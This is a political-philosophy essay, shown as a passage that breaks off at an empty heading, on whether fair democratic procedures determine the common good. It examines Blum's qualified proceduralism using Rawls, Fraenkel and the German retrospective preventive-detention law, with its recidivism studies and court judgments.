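# Can Fair Procedures and Public Reasoning Determine the Common Good?

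## What is the common good, and what would it mean for a procedure to determine it?

The common good is what the members of a political community share, and owe to one another, as members. Aristotle sorted constitutions by whether rulers governed in the common interest or in their own. Thomas Aquinas held that law exists for the sake of the common good, and in the eighteenth century Jean-Jacques Rousseau argued that the state does too. People still invoke the common good, often when they want someone to give something up. In *Working for the Common Good*, Jonny Thakkar (2022) mentions a landlord who should let a coastal path cross his property and a drug company that should sell vaccines at cost price.

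Christian Blum's *Determining the Common Good* (2012) records two complaints about the idea of a common good. Some critics suspect that it would commit all citizens to a single way of life, which is hard to reconcile with a democracy whose citizens differ in religion and outlook. Others, like the political philosopher Brian Barry, suspect that the phrase is a smoke-screen for partisan aims, too vague to pick out any policy. Proceduralists try to meet both complaints by holding that the common good of a society is whatever its fair democratic procedures produce, so that nobody has to draw up a list of goods beforehand. Judging that claim requires first clarifying what the common good covers and what it would mean for a procedure to determine it.

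### Shared interests and the facilities that serve them

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Common Good*, the term can refer either to certain interests that citizens have in common or to the facilities they maintain because those facilities serve these interests. People may say that a new public library will serve the common good, or that the library is part of it. Similarly, a working judicial system serves citizens' shared interest in the security of their persons and property. Facilities in this sense include institutions and practices, such as private property or freedom of speech, as well as buildings and parks.

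Even when the members of a community agree on their shared interests, they still have much to decide, because those interests are abstract and many facilities could serve each one. Two neighbours may agree that everyone needs to be safe at night but disagree about whether to pay for more police or better street lighting.

These interests are special because of the relationship among the people who have them. Members of a family have to look after the family home because they are a family, and on the common-good view fellow citizens have a comparable, if less intimate, obligation to one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a hypothetical well-run country in which every public post is filled, high salaries attract competent judges and legislators, mutual surveillance keeps them honest, and nobody cares about anything beyond their own family and friends. Philosophers in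 the common-good tradition still find a moral defect in this country, because no one there cares about the rule of law or the fellow citizens it protects.

This dependence on a relationship separates the common good from total welfare, the sum of how well everyone's life goes. A utilitarian can calculate total welfare without knowing who is related to whom, and then ask whether honouring a relationship would raise the sum. Thakkar repeats the familiar objection that such a theory might in principle require a small minority to become slaves of the rest. He adds that if the common good simply meant aggregate welfare, nobody would lose anything by dropping the term. A believer in total welfare may still want citizens to care about the common good. John Stuart Mill did, because he thought societies do better when citizens care about it, but he saw that concern as a means to welfare and not the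 foundation of political morality.

The common good is also different from what economists call public goods. A good is public in the economist's sense when one person's enjoyment of it leaves no less for others and nobody can keep others from enjoying it. The standard example is national defence. These properties explain why markets supply too little of such goods. Some parts of the common good fit this definition, but others do not. A university can turn students away and run out of places, yet a community may have good reason to count it among its common facilities.

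Thakkar shows that little would count as the common good if it included only what benefits every member of a society. Some citizens gain nothing from a national opera once its cost is counted, and even contract enforcement, which may benefit everyone, benefits the rich more than the poor. Theorists have responded to this unevenness in two ways.

### Communal and distributive conceptions

On a communal conception, citizens who are considering a law set aside their private and sectional interests and ask how well it serves the interests they have as citizens. In a debate about trade rules, a steelworker would think about national security and a productive economy rather than jobs in steel. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to a family whose house is on fire, where everyone works to save the house and nobody insists on saving their own bedroom first.

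On a distributive conception, the steelworker's interest in steel jobs still counts. Groups have partly competing claims on what the community provides, and a principle of distribution determines how the community should answer them. Joshua Cohen, a theorist of deliberative democracy (collective decision by equal citizens who give one another reasons as well as votes), gives the example of the American philosopher John Rawls's "difference principle", under which social and economic inequalities are just only if they work to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged. Rawls himself used the term "common good" only for the conditions that serve equal citizens' interests in basic liberties and fair opportunity, and he brought in the difference principle mainly where appealing to those interests could not settle the matter.

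The disagreement matters for procedures because it changes what a vote expresses, so two elections with identical rules could be deciding different questions. A citizen who votes in the communal spirit judges what everyone needs as a citizen, while one who votes in the distributive spirit may be pressing a claim that must then be weighed against other people's claims.

### Procedural and substantive conceptions

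The dispute between procedural and substantive accounts cuts across that one. A substantive account states what the common good contains without referring to how anyone decided on it. The content can be rich, as in Aristotle's picture of citizens who pursue philosophy, music and statesmanship together, or fairly spare, as in Rawls's pairing of liberty and opportunity. Either way, the account supplies a substantive standard that a law can fail to meet no matter how large a majority supports it.

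The central thesis of Blum's procedural account is that the common good consists in the output of a political system whose procedures meet certain normative and functional standards. "Output" here means the laws, budgets and executive decisions of the system taken as a whole. The normative standards require that all citizens can take part on fair and equal terms. The functional standards require that institutions respond to the interests citizens assert and turn them into policy effectively, without wasting resources.

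Suppose a town votes, after a fair campaign, to close its only library. Someone whose substantive account of the common good includes access to learning can say that the town has damaged its common good. A proceduralist asks only whether everyone had an equal say and whether the council responded to what people asked for and carried it out competently. If so, then on this view the closure is part of what the town's common good consists in, and a critic has no further standard to appeal to.

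### Cakes, trials and bets

In some ordinary cases, a fair procedure settles what counts as a fair result. In *A Theory of Justice*, first published in 1971, Rawls (1999) distinguishes these cases from two other kinds.

Several people want to divide a cake and consider equal shares fair. One of them cuts the cake and takes the last piece. Because the others choose first, the cutter can get the largest possible share only by cutting equal slices. Rawls calls this perfect procedural justice because a standard of fair division exists before the cake is cut, and the procedure is sure to meet it if the cutter can cut evenly and wants as much cake as possible. He thought perfect procedural justice was rare, if not impossible, in cases of much practical interest.

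A criminal trial also has a prior standard, since the court should convict defendants if and only if they committed the offence. No set of legal rules achieves this every time, so a trial is an example of imperfect procedural justice. Even if the judge, jury and lawyers all do their work properly, an innocent person may still go to prison.

Gambling is different because nothing apart from the betting itself settles who ought to end up with how much money. The bets are fair if everyone joins in voluntarily, nobody cheats, and each bet has an expected gain of zero. For example, staking £10 to win £10 on the toss of a fair coin gives ½ × £10 − ½ × £10 = £0. After a series of fair bets, any distribution of cash is fair, or, in Rawls's more careful wording, at least not unfair. He calls this pure procedural justice. *Procedural justice* (2015), an entry in *The Cambridge Rawls Lexicon*, describes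 the dependence between procedure and outcome as running in opposite directions. With the cake and the trial, the procedure is just because of the outcomes it produces, whereas a fairly conducted lottery, the entry's own example of pure procedural justice, makes its outcome just.

Rawls attached two conditions to pure procedural justice. First, people must actually carry out the procedure. Almost any distribution of money could have resulted from fair bets, so the fact that a distribution could have come about that way doesn't make it just. Second, they must carry out the procedure in fair circumstances. Rawls wanted to treat the distribution of income and wealth as a matter of pure procedural justice, but he thought this possible only against the background of a just constitution and just economic institutions. Even then, he said the outcome would be just whatever it happened to be, "at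 least so long as it is within a certain range."

Democratic politics could resemble the trial or the bets. Fabienne Peter (2008), in *Pure Epistemic Proceduralism*, applies Rawls's distinction to the legitimacy of democratic decisions, by which she means their binding force. Some theorists believe that a correct decision exists independently of the vote, perhaps the one that realises the "true" common good, and they value democracy partly because it tends to reach that decision. On their view, democracy resembles the trial. A pure proceduralist about legitimacy appeals to no standard outside the procedure. Proceduralism about the common good goes further, because it rules out a kind of disagreement that proceduralism about legitimacy allows. A citizen can accept that a decision binds her and still think it bad for the community, but if the decision constitutes the common good, she must be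 wrong to think it bad.

Proceduralists about the common good treat elections and legislation like a series of fair bets, and both of Rawls's conditions carry over. The assembly must actually meet, so a theorist cannot work out what a fair assembly would have chosen and announce the result as the common good. The proceduralist must also explain what makes the conditions of its meeting fair. The comparison with betting is weakest when voters argue, since gamblers have no need to argue about who ought to win. Citizens at least behave as if there were a right answer, in that they constantly argue about which policy is better and, as the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron has noted, often vote for what they think is the general good of society and not for their own advantage.

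### Finding and making

To "determine" something can mean to find out what it is or to decide what it will be, and the two meanings are easily confused. A laboratory determines a patient's blood group in the first sense, so a mistake makes its report false but leaves the blood group unchanged. A legislature determines the speed limit in the second sense. It can choose a foolish limit, but its vote cannot be a false report, because the vote sets the limit.

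Proceduralism, as Blum understands it, holds that citizens create the common good. They have what he calls "defining power" over it, meaning that its content follows from their interests. He also considers a version, which he traces to the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet, in which citizens discover the common good. On this version, the common good consists of objective criteria, which political procedures identify and put into effect. To keep the thesis that the output of an adequate system *necessarily* is the common good, defenders of this version would have to claim that an adequate procedure always succeeds. Blum thinks this is plainly untenable, since no method of inquiry outside logical inference guarantees success. Defenders can retreat to the weaker claim that fair procedures usually find the common good, but they then need a standard for what counts as a failure.

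### Disagreement, public reason and reconstruction

Much of the appeal of procedures comes from persistent disagreement. Rawls uses the term "reasonable pluralism" for the fact that people who reason in good faith still arrive at different and incompatible views of the good life. Ignorance and selfishness also cause disagreement, but removing them would not end it, because evidence conflicts and people with different experiences weigh the same considerations differently. Peter draws a democratic conclusion, arguing that to respect this pluralism, a society must let people take part in judging its arrangements, and that looking after their well-being on their behalf is not enough.

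Public reason is another response to the same fact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Reason* defines it as the requirement that the rules of common life be in some sense justifiable or acceptable to everyone over whom they claim authority. Citizens who follow it justify shared rules with reasons that all reasonable citizens could accept. If a councillor wants the library shut on Sundays because scripture forbids work, only some of her neighbours could accept her reason, but all of them could accept that the staff need a day off. Rawls, in *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited* (1997), applied the idea to fundamental political questions, so library hours would probably fall outside his version.

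Philosophers also speak of "reconstructing" a practice or a theory, which means making explicit the commitments its participants or adherents already have. Jürgen Habermas reconstructs the practice of argument by asking what speakers must presuppose whenever they argue in earnest, for instance that the better reason should prevail rather than the greater power. Blum reconstructs a theory, proceduralism. He observes that proceduralists tend to argue only by attacking substantive accounts. Those attacks could succeed even if proceduralism itself rested on tacit premises that nobody can defend. He therefore asks which premises a proceduralist ought to hold, and whether they support the claim that the common good is whatever fair procedures produce.

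## Why would the common good be whatever fair procedures produce?

Proceduralism is easiest to understand as an answer to the two suspicions about the common good. For the first, Blum cites the political philosopher Will Kymlicka and borrows his phrase "common way of life". If such a way of life bound every citizen before anyone voted, a parliament that departed from it would act illegitimately, however many people wanted the change. Members of religious minorities could still vote, but only for what the common way of life already allowed.

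Blum takes the wording of the second suspicion, "a handy smoke-screen", from Barry's 1964 essay on the public interest. The complaint was familiar at the time. In *What Is the Public Interest?*, which explains the title of their journal *The Public Interest*, Daniel Bell and Irving Kristol (1965) granted that people had probably done as much mischief in the name of the public interest as in the name of anything else. They also mentioned political scientists who wanted to discard the phrase, along with "the common good". In *Eine integrative Theorie des Gemeinwohls*, a longer work in German, Blum (2013) adds that politicians appeal to the common good in fields as varied as security, the environment and culture, which makes it look as if the phrase merely covers unconnected special interests.

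In response to Kymlicka's worry, a proceduralist can say that no way of life is fixed in advance, because the common good depends on a process in which every citizen has an equal say. In response to Barry's, a proceduralist can say that one test applies in every field of policy. To find out whether a motorway or a museum serves the common good, we check whether fair and functioning democratic procedures authorised it.

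This second reply works better after a vote than before one. Under it, a minister can't claim the common good for a plan that parliament has rejected. But if the common good is whatever parliament will decide, the concept can't help a legislator who is still deciding how to vote on the motorway. It would have to supply what Barry called a "range of considerations in support of a policy", and proceduralism supplies none until the policy has passed.

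### Fraenkel and Schubert

Blum traces modern proceduralism to two political scientists who wrote in the 1960s, the German Ernst Fraenkel and the American Glendon Schubert. Fraenkel had lived through the collapse of the Weimar Republic, emigrated to the United States in 1938 and later taught in Berlin. Hubertus Buchstein's critical study *‚Gretchenfrage‘ ohne klare Antwort* (2002) describes how Fraenkel used rival conceptions of the common good to distinguish democratic West Germany from the communist East. Fraenkel argued in 1964 that totalitarian dictatorships assume an *a priori* common good, one that exists before any political argument and is detailed enough to serve as a programme of action. On this assumption, citizens who disagree have failed to see the common good, and rulers who claim to see it may impose it on them. In a pluralist democracy, by contrast, Fraenkel held that the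 common good exists only *a posteriori*, as the result of negotiation, discussion and compromise among groups with different interests.

Fraenkel compared this result to the resultant in a parallelogram of forces, the diagram physicists use to find the combined effect of two forces. Many critics in the 1960s and 1970s took him to mean that whatever the pulling and pushing of interest groups produced was the common good. Buchstein points out that they overlooked two conditions in Fraenkel's definition. The balance between the groups must meet the minimum requirements of a just social order, and no important group may experience it as a violation. Fraenkel included the condition of justice because he thought that a system answerable only to the people's will had no barrier against grossly unfair decisions. He therefore did have a substantive standard, but it was vague because it rested on justice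 and equity and, as Buchstein complains, he hardly explained either.

Schubert is an even less likely founder. Fraenkel took from Schubert's 1960 book, also called *The Public Interest*, a classification of American theories into those that identified the common good with a pre-existing good of all, with public opinion, or with the outcome of group pressures. But according to an essay from the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, Schubert concluded that "there is no public interest theory worthy of the name" and denied there could or should be one. Proceduralists can take from Fraenkel the idea that the common good comes at the end of political argument, but neither he nor Schubert held that a fair procedure is enough to produce it.

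### How interests become policy

Blum explains proceduralism with an input-output model. Citizens put their interests into the political system through elections, referendums and petitions. Institutions turn these interests into policies, which are the output. Suppose the residents of a valley petition for a flood barrier and elect councillors who promise to build one. The council is responsive if it takes up the demand, effective if the barrier gets built, and efficient if it makes the best use of the money and time available.

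Judging a decision by the procedure that produced it is attractive when people disagree about what counts as a good result. Brian Flanagan (2024), in *A Dilemma for Proceduralist Theories of Democracy*, describes a related view, that a law is democratic because of how it was made and not because of its content. He counts Waldron and the political philosopher Thomas Christiano among its defenders. They want to avoid judging decisions by standards that citizens dispute, and Flanagan compares them to legal positivists, who separate what the law is from whether it is good. The law could not settle a moral dispute if people had to resolve that dispute before they could tell what the law was.

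The same reasoning can apply to the common good. If "the common good" means the correct ranking of flood barriers against schools, the losing side in every vote can keep claiming that its own ranking serves the common good. Defining the common good as what the council fairly decided settles that claim. This helps a community that has to act together, although a shared rule about which decisions to accept would provide much of the same benefit without saying what those decisions are worth.

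### Would a definition make voting superfluous?

The usual objection to substantive accounts is that they would leave voters nothing useful to do. Suppose theorists produced a complete definition of the common good, naming the goods it consists of and the actions that would realise them. Voting for those actions would give the government no new information, and voting for anything else would damage the common good. It would then be reasonable to let the people who know the definition govern. Proceduralists find this paternalism unacceptable, so they reject substantive definitions and conclude that the common good is whatever the right procedures produce.

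In his 2013 paper, Blum accepts this argument against what he calls strong substantialism, the view that a theory can give a complete list of concrete goods ready to put into effect. But a substantive standard can be much less than a complete list. Someone may hold that no policy serves the common good if it poisons the water supply, and have no view about whether the town should build a tramline or a swimming pool. Blum calls such standards negative, because they exclude policies without choosing any, and abstract, because citizens still have to specify them. Citizens still need to vote under these standards, because knowing that the water must stay clean doesn't tell them what to build. Fraenkel was attacking the idea of a common good detailed enough to be a programme of action, so he could still keep his minimum standards.

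Even a complete list would not automatically justify putting experts in charge. A doctor may know which operation her patient needs, but she has no right to perform it against his wishes. Citizens could similarly have a right to decide matters that other people understand better. Expert knowledge would justify expert rule only if realising the common good mattered more than this right, which someone who believes in a complete list can deny.

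Even if every substantive account failed, that would not establish proceduralism, because Schubert's position would also remain. Perhaps there is no common good, and fair procedures produce only decisions.

Blum sums up the proceduralist thesis with a sentence from Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson's *What Deliberative Democracy Means* (2004): "Once the right procedures are in place, whatever emerges from them is right." But Gutmann and Thompson reject this view. The sentence comes from their explanation of the appeal of a "purely procedural conception" of deliberative democracy, whose simplicity they count as an advantage "on its face". A few pages earlier they write that "no single method can justify whatever results from its implementation", and give a war of aggression as an example of what no method should be able to justify. Their own proposal combines procedural and substantive principles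 and treats both as provisional, so citizens can revise either through further deliberation.

Blum also cites them for the argument against substantive definitions, but there too they are reporting what pure proceduralists say. This version is more careful than the one about complete lists. These proceduralists agree that religious freedom and basic health care are important and that racial discrimination is usually wrong. They insist only that citizens and their accountable representatives, rather than theorists, should judge whether a particular law discriminates and whether something else outweighs the wrong. This argument has force even against an abstract standard, because somebody must apply that standard. But it concerns who has the authority to decide, so it does not show that the majority's decision *is* the common good.

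### From what citizens want to what is good for them

The negative argument leaves so much open that the case for proceduralism depends on whether there are positive reasons for it. Blum thinks the most promising basis is subjectivism, the view that things are good only because individuals value them. He uses "interest" to mean a conscious state in which a person desires, prefers or seeks something she considers valuable. This is narrower than everyday usage, in which an operation can be in the best interest of a patient who doesn't want it. People can discover these interests by introspection, tell others about them and assert them in politics. Under subjectivism, each person determines what is good for her, so nobody has a reason to override her wishes for her own good.

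Applied to politics, this becomes what Blum calls the sovereignty principle, that citizens have defining power over the common good. A policy serves the common good to the extent that citizens value it. Because this principle alone doesn't help when citizens value different things, Blum adds a procedural principle. Citizens exercise their defining power through political procedures that let them assert their interests, and these procedures must meet standards of equal participation, effectiveness and efficiency.

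He takes his two-step argument for equal participation from Christiano. First, everyone's interests deserve equal consideration, because interests are important and, in Christiano's words, "no one's interests matter more than anyone else's." This does not yet require equal votes, because some citizens know more than others about how institutions work and which demands a government could meet. A council of well-meaning experts might study everyone's interests and serve them better than the citizens could themselves.

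The second step is meant to rule out this council. Christiano argues that people understand their own interests better than those of others, and tend to interpret other people's interests in the light of their own. A transport planner who drives everywhere may want to help residents without cars and still underestimate how much they need a late bus. Christiano calls this a cognitive bias, and neither goodwill nor expertise removes it. Blum concludes that all citizens need the same right to assert their interests through political participation, to guard against the effects of this bias.

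Gutmann and Thompson describe a case that fits part of this argument. In the early 1990s, an Oregon commission ranked several hundred medical conditions and treatments for Medicaid, the public health programme for people on low incomes, mainly by comparing costs and benefits. The commission tried in good faith to do the most good with a limited budget, but it ranked capping a tooth well above removing an appendix. After a public outcry, it held community meetings and produced a list that most observers thought better, but few of the poor citizens whom the policy would affect most took part in the process.

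The case shows how far well-meant expert judgement can depart from what people think is right, although the odd ranking may have come from the cost-benefit method rather than the commissioners' view of their own interests. It is weaker evidence for equal political power, because the community meetings only informed a decision that the commission and the legislature made. Experts who misread other people's interests could correct many of their mistakes by listening to everyone. A defender of equal votes can answer that the same bias would affect how experts interpret what people tell them, and that citizens can correct experts if they can vote them out.

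Blum needs less argument for the two functional standards, effectiveness and efficiency. If citizens define the common good through their interests, procedures must be effective, turning those interests into policy without losing or distorting them. Procedures must also be efficient because money and time are scarce.

However, effectiveness creates a difficulty for representative government. Flanagan gives the example of Edmund Burke, an eighteenth-century politician who voted to reduce barriers to Irish trade with Britain over the objections of the Bristol electors he represented. On the input-output model, such a vote looks like a malfunction, yet many people think a good representative may sometimes do what Burke did. Flanagan argues that proceduralists have trouble allowing for such votes. If political equality means equal influence over the content of laws, representatives must act as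 delegates who carry out their constituents' wishes. If it means only equal influence over the choice of a decision procedure, citizens could fairly choose to have a single elected ruler make all the laws.

Blum uses both principles to make the positive case for proceduralism. Citizens' interests determine what the common good is, and an adequate political system realises those interests fairly, effectively and efficiently, so its output is the common good.

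Subjectivism alone does not support the step from what is good for individuals to what is good for the community. Suppose a town can afford either a bus service, which 60 residents want, or a library, which the other 40 want. Subjectivism implies that the bus service is good for the 60 and the library for the 40, but not that the bus service is good for the town. To conclude that, a proceduralist must also claim that when interests conflict, the good of the community consists in satisfying them on fair terms. This claim is plausible, but it relies on the premise that everyone's interests count equally, and Christiano does not present that premise as true only because citizens happen to value equality.

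### Does popular sovereignty need subjectivism?

Blum presents subjectivism as a way to make sense of popular sovereignty, the idea that citizens collectively and autonomously shape the welfare of their community. But the two ideas are separable. A woman may have the right to choose her own career even though some careers would make her miserable, and a people may likewise have the right to govern itself even though some of its choices would harm it. Blum's own history of the subject supports this, since he traces popular sovereignty to Rousseau's *Social Contract* but in the 2013 paper classes Rousseau with Condorcet among the objectivists, who think that voters discover the common good.

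Blum would reply that objectivism makes citizens less sovereign than they seem. If voting serves only to detect an independent common good, citizens have a claim to take part only because their votes help to detect it, and they cannot shape it by what they want. This objection is serious if the common good is settled in every detail. It has much less force if objective standards rule out some policies and leave many others open, because citizens then have a great deal left to shape.

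One can therefore defend popular sovereignty without subjectivism, but the proceduralist thesis requires something like it. Citizens' right to decide explains why they may choose the bus. To explain why the bus must then be part of the common good, a proceduralist has to show that their choice makes it good, and Blum offers subjectivism as a way to show this. However, if nothing apart from citizens' interests determines the common good, it is hard to see how citizens could ever be mistaken about it.

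## Can citizens who follow a fair procedure be wrong about the common good?

Rousseau wrote in *The Social Contract* that we always will our own good, but "do not always see what that is." Blum finds in this remark the decisive argument against proceduralism, which he calls the problem of error. Citizens' interests can be misguided, and a policy that realises them may then do nothing for the common good or even damage it. If so, a fair and functioning system does not *necessarily* produce the common good.

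Blum lists three ways interests can go wrong: citizens may have false beliefs about matters relevant to the decision, lack important information, or draw inconsistent conclusions from accurate information. A town might, for example, spend its flood budget on a higher river wall because everyone believes the water comes from the river, when in fact the drains overflow. This could happen even if everyone had an equal vote and the council built the wall on time and within budget. A more responsive and effective council would not help, because it would only carry out the same mistaken decision more exactly.

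Proceduralists can explain some political failures. If officials had thrown away ballots, or a contractor had stolen half the money, the town would have fallen short of the procedural standards. They have more trouble explaining a mistake that citizens make while following a fair procedure. Blum says that on the subjectivist view, it is meaningless, not just false, to call something unethical if a community collectively values it. A subjectivist could instead call the criticism intelligible but false. But even this milder view fits badly with how people talk about their own past decisions. When the drains overflow again, the residents will probably say that they were wrong to build the wall. A proceduralist has to say that the wall was part of the common good when the residents voted for it and stopped being so when they voted for something else.

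### Replacing actual citizens with informed ones

Some theorists avoid this result by changing whose interests count. They say the common good is what the political system would produce if its members were fully informed and rational. Blum calls this the idealisation strategy and attributes it to Robert Dahl's *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989) and Joshua Cohen's "Deliberation and Democratic Legitimacy" (1989). Fully informed residents would have known about the drains and voted to replace them, so on this view the actual residents were wrong to choose the wall.

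Blum considers this a pyrrhic victory. Proceduralism was attractive because it treated actual citizens as the people who shape the welfare of their community. If hypothetical citizens shape it instead, the theory implies that actual citizens are unfit to do so, and Blum thinks this could easily lead to paternalistic rule. He concludes that proceduralists face a dilemma. Either the interests of actual citizens define the common good, and those citizens cannot be wrong about it, or the choices of idealised citizens define it, and proceduralists have given up the popular sovereignty that made their view plausible.

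Proceduralists who define the common good as what fully informed citizens would choose can no longer compare it to the result of a fair bet, because gamblers actually place their bets but no assembly of fully informed citizens ever meets. The charge that this definition is paternalistic is weaker. An engineer who knows that residents would choose new drains if they were informed has no more right to overrule their vote than a doctor has to operate on an unwilling patient. Someone who accepts the definition can draw a democratic conclusion from it, such as that the town should publish a survey of the drains before it votes again.

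### Qualified proceduralism

Blum's own solution keeps the actual citizens but limits what their decisions can establish. On his view, which he calls qualified proceduralism, the output of a political system is the common good if and only if it meets two conditions:

(a) The system's procedures are normatively and functionally adequate, in the sense that traditional proceduralists already require.

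(b) The output does not violate certain substantive and objective standards, which experts determine.

Democratic authorisation is therefore necessary but no longer sufficient. Blum calls the standards objective, meaning that they do not depend on what citizens actually want and that people can come to know them. They must also be substantive, because they are meant for finding faults in decisions that satisfy every procedural standard. Blum's 2013 paper describes them as "framework conditions" for the democratic process.

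Blum leaves it to empirical experts in particular fields, not political philosophers, to spell out these substantive standards. The experts can disqualify a policy but cannot put another in its place. If hydrologists design an excellent flood barrier and parliament rejects it, the barrier is not part of the common good. This limit on experts is also Blum's answer to the charge that substantive standards make voting unnecessary.

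Read literally, the definition applies to the system's output as a whole, so a single bad law would prevent everything else the system did from being the common good. Blum can hardly intend this, since he goes on to ask whether particular political actions serve the common good. The definition works better if we apply it to one law at a time.

### Germany's law on retrospective preventive detention

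Blum illustrates his proposal with a German law from 2004. German courts can order preventive detention (*Sicherungsverwahrung*), which keeps offenders locked up after they have served their prison sentences because they are likely to commit further serious offences. Ordinarily, the convicting court orders it at sentencing. The 2004 law let courts order it later, for prisoners whose original judgment had not provided for it. Its supporters, who had a majority in both legislative chambers, argued that detaining prisoners indefinitely would serve the common good if psychological evaluation indicated that they would threaten the public after release. The law passed with great public approval.

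A traditional proceduralist would have to conclude that the law served the common good because it came from a fair procedure. Blum disagrees because criminologists later found that psychological evaluations do not accurately predict whether prisoners will offend again. He infers that the vast majority of people detained under the law were probably no threat, and that the law had no significant impact on collective welfare. In his terms, the experts identified a substantive standard that showed the law to be irrelevant to the common good, even though the procedure was fair.

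Predictions of dangerousness are usually hard to test, because a person in detention has little chance to prove them wrong. German courts made a test possible by interpreting the new rules narrowly and refusing many requests for retrospective detention, often because the facts that suggested danger had not first come to light during the prison sentence. After these refusals, almost 200 prisoners whom prisons or prosecutors considered highly dangerous, often with the support of expert reports, had gone free by the end of 2009. *Risikofaktoren für gravierende Rückfalldelinquenz* (Alex, 2015) reports the final results of a Ruhr University Bochum study that used the federal register of convictions to see what they did after release.

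The Bochum researchers obtained data on 131 people, ten of whom had died. Sixty-three of the remaining 121 (52%) had a new conviction, but 25 of them received only a fine or a suspended sentence. Nineteen of the 121 (15.7%) had committed serious violent or sexual offences. According to Alex, this matches the rate other researchers have found among prisoners released in the ordinary way. The 19 differed from the other 102 in the seriousness of their criminal records, but not in how dangerous the experts had judged them to be. Seventeen of the 19 had already met the formal conditions for ordinary preventive detention at their earlier conviction, so courts could have considered detaining them without the 2004 law.

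*Kriminalprognose und Legalbewährung*, a separate chapter by Alex, summarises several other studies. The criminologist Jörg Kinzig, on whose work Blum also relies, checked the records of 22 people who had left preventive detention for formal reasons. Eight had offended again, mostly through theft or traffic offences, and courts ordered preventive detention again for two of them, one for arson and one for robbery. Müller and Stolpmann examined 25 cases in which the authorities had unsuccessfully sought retrospective detention. Over an average of 27 months, ten of these people had no new offence on record, eight had minor ones, and seven (28%) had committed an offence for which they were sentenced to at least a year in prison. In Pennsylvania, 438 mentally disordered offenders whom experts had considered dangerous went free after a court decision in 1971, and 14% of them behaved violently within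 four years.

These figures are limited because a register of convictions omits crimes that nobody reported or solved, and because the people whom courts detained may have been more dangerous than those they released. Still, in the Bochum group, predictions of serious violence were wrong more than five times as often as they were right.

### What the courts decided

Judges also condemned retrospective detention, but for different reasons. The best-known judgment, the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of M. v. Germany* (2009), concerned a 1998 law rather than the 2004 one. In 1986 a German court convicted M. of attempted murder and robbery, sentenced him to five years in prison and ordered preventive detention. A first preventive detention could then last no more than ten years. Parliament abolished that limit in 1998, even for people already in detention, and German courts used the new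 law to hold M. beyond September 2001, when he would otherwise have gone free.

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court upheld this prolongation in February 2004. Under its case law, parliament may change the consequences of past events if the change matters more "for the common good" than protecting people's legitimate expectations. The judges decided by six votes to two that the duty to protect the public outweighed M.'s reliance on the ten-year limit.

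The judges of the European Court of Human Rights unanimously disagreed. They found a violation of the right to liberty because the 1986 conviction could justify only the ten years of preventive detention that the law then allowed, and the further crimes the authorities feared were not specific enough to justify more. They also found that Germany had increased M.'s penalty after his offence. The German government had argued that preventive detention was not a penalty, but the judges saw no substantial difference between M.'s living conditions and those of an ordinary prisoner. They noted that nobody can predict with full certainty whether a person will reoffend, but they used this to show how hard it was for a detainee to win release. M. would have won even if the assessments of his dangerousness had been accurate.

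Merkel's *Case Note* discusses a later Strasbourg case, Haidn v. Germany of January 2011, which did concern detention ordered retrospectively. On 4 May 2011, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled on both kinds of detention, including the kind Blum discusses. According to the court's *Provisions on preventive detention unconstitutional* (2011), the judges declared all the rules on imposing and extending preventive detention incompatible with the right to liberty, because the rules did not make it different enough from a prison sentence. They also held that both retrospective forms violated the legitimate expectations of the people concerned. To avoid releasing everyone at once, they kept the rules in force until the end of May 2013 at the latest. Meanwhile, courts could use the retrospective forms only for people who had a mental disorder and posed a high risk of committing the most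 serious violent or sexual crimes.

These judgments support Blum's claim that a fair democratic procedure can produce a law that violates a substantive standard. But the judges took their standards from a constitution and a human rights treaty, while Blum expects criminologists to provide them.

### Mistakes about means and mistakes about ends

Blum claims that proceduralism based on subjectivism cannot explain how citizens could be in error. But a subjectivist can admit mistakes about means. Residents who want clean water may vote for cheap pipes that they wrongly believe to be safe. If the pipes leach lead, the residents have failed to get what they wanted, and we can say so without a standard independent of their interests. The errors that Blum lists (false beliefs, missing information and inconsistent inferences) can all be mistakes about means. Rousseau's remark also fits this reading,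 since he thought that people want their own good and go wrong only in identifying it.

This rescues subjectivism, but not the claim that whatever fair procedures produce is the common good. The town chose the pipes fairly, so on that claim they belong to its common good even while they poison the residents. A proceduralist might answer that the political system failed a functional standard, because it was not effective in realising the residents' interest in clean water. But then someone has to test the water to find out whether the procedure was adequate. That test assesses the content of the decision regardless of how the town reached it, so the proceduralist's functional standard is a substantive one.

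Blum can also reply that some mistakes concern ends. Consider a majority that knows all the relevant facts and votes to keep a small religious group out of the public swimming pool, only because it dislikes them. The majority gets exactly what it wants. A subjectivist can point out that the excluded people wanted something else, but they had an equal vote and lost. A critic who says the decision was bad for the town has to find fault with what the majority wanted, and an objective standard would help with that.

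Blum's experts are little help with mistakes about ends. An engineer can discover that the pipes are unsafe, but no empirical expert can discover by measurement that it is wrong to exclude people out of dislike. Qualified proceduralism therefore works best for mistakes about means, which a subjectivist could already recognise. To deal with mistakes about ends, Blum would need standards that engineers and criminologists cannot supply.

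### Why the detention figures are not enough

The detention case also depends on a value that the criminologists did not discover. If courts had detained all 121 people in the Bochum study, they would have prevented 19 of them from committing serious crimes, including the sexual abuse of children and an attempted murder. They would also have locked up 102 people who went on to commit no such crime. Someone who gives no weight to the liberty of convicted offenders can accept these figures and still support the law. Blum's statement that the law had no significant impact on collective welfare does not follow from a high rate of false predictions, because preventing 19 people from committing serious crimes would be significant. The figures count against the law only if we already give enough weight to the liberty of the other 102. Criminologists can estimate how many harmless people a rule would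 detain for each dangerous one, but they cannot determine from that estimate whether the number is acceptable.

Blum's best reply is that the law's supporters had already accepted the value in question. They proposed to detain people who would be a threat, and presumably did not want to detain anyone else, so the law served their own aims poorly. This reply is reasonable, but it treats the law as another mistake about means. It judges the law by what citizens wanted, whereas Blum asked for standards that do not depend on what citizens want.

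He could instead state the value openly, as the Federal Constitutional Court did. It described preventive detention as a "special sacrifice" that the detainee makes for the safety of others, and concluded that the state must meet strict requirements before it can demand one. The standard then comes from a constitution or a moral argument, and criminologists report whether a law meets it. This makes qualified proceduralism more plausible, but the experts no longer determine the standards. Someone also has to argue that liberty deserves this protection, and explain where the argument gets its authority if most citizens reject it.

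### Who chooses the experts?

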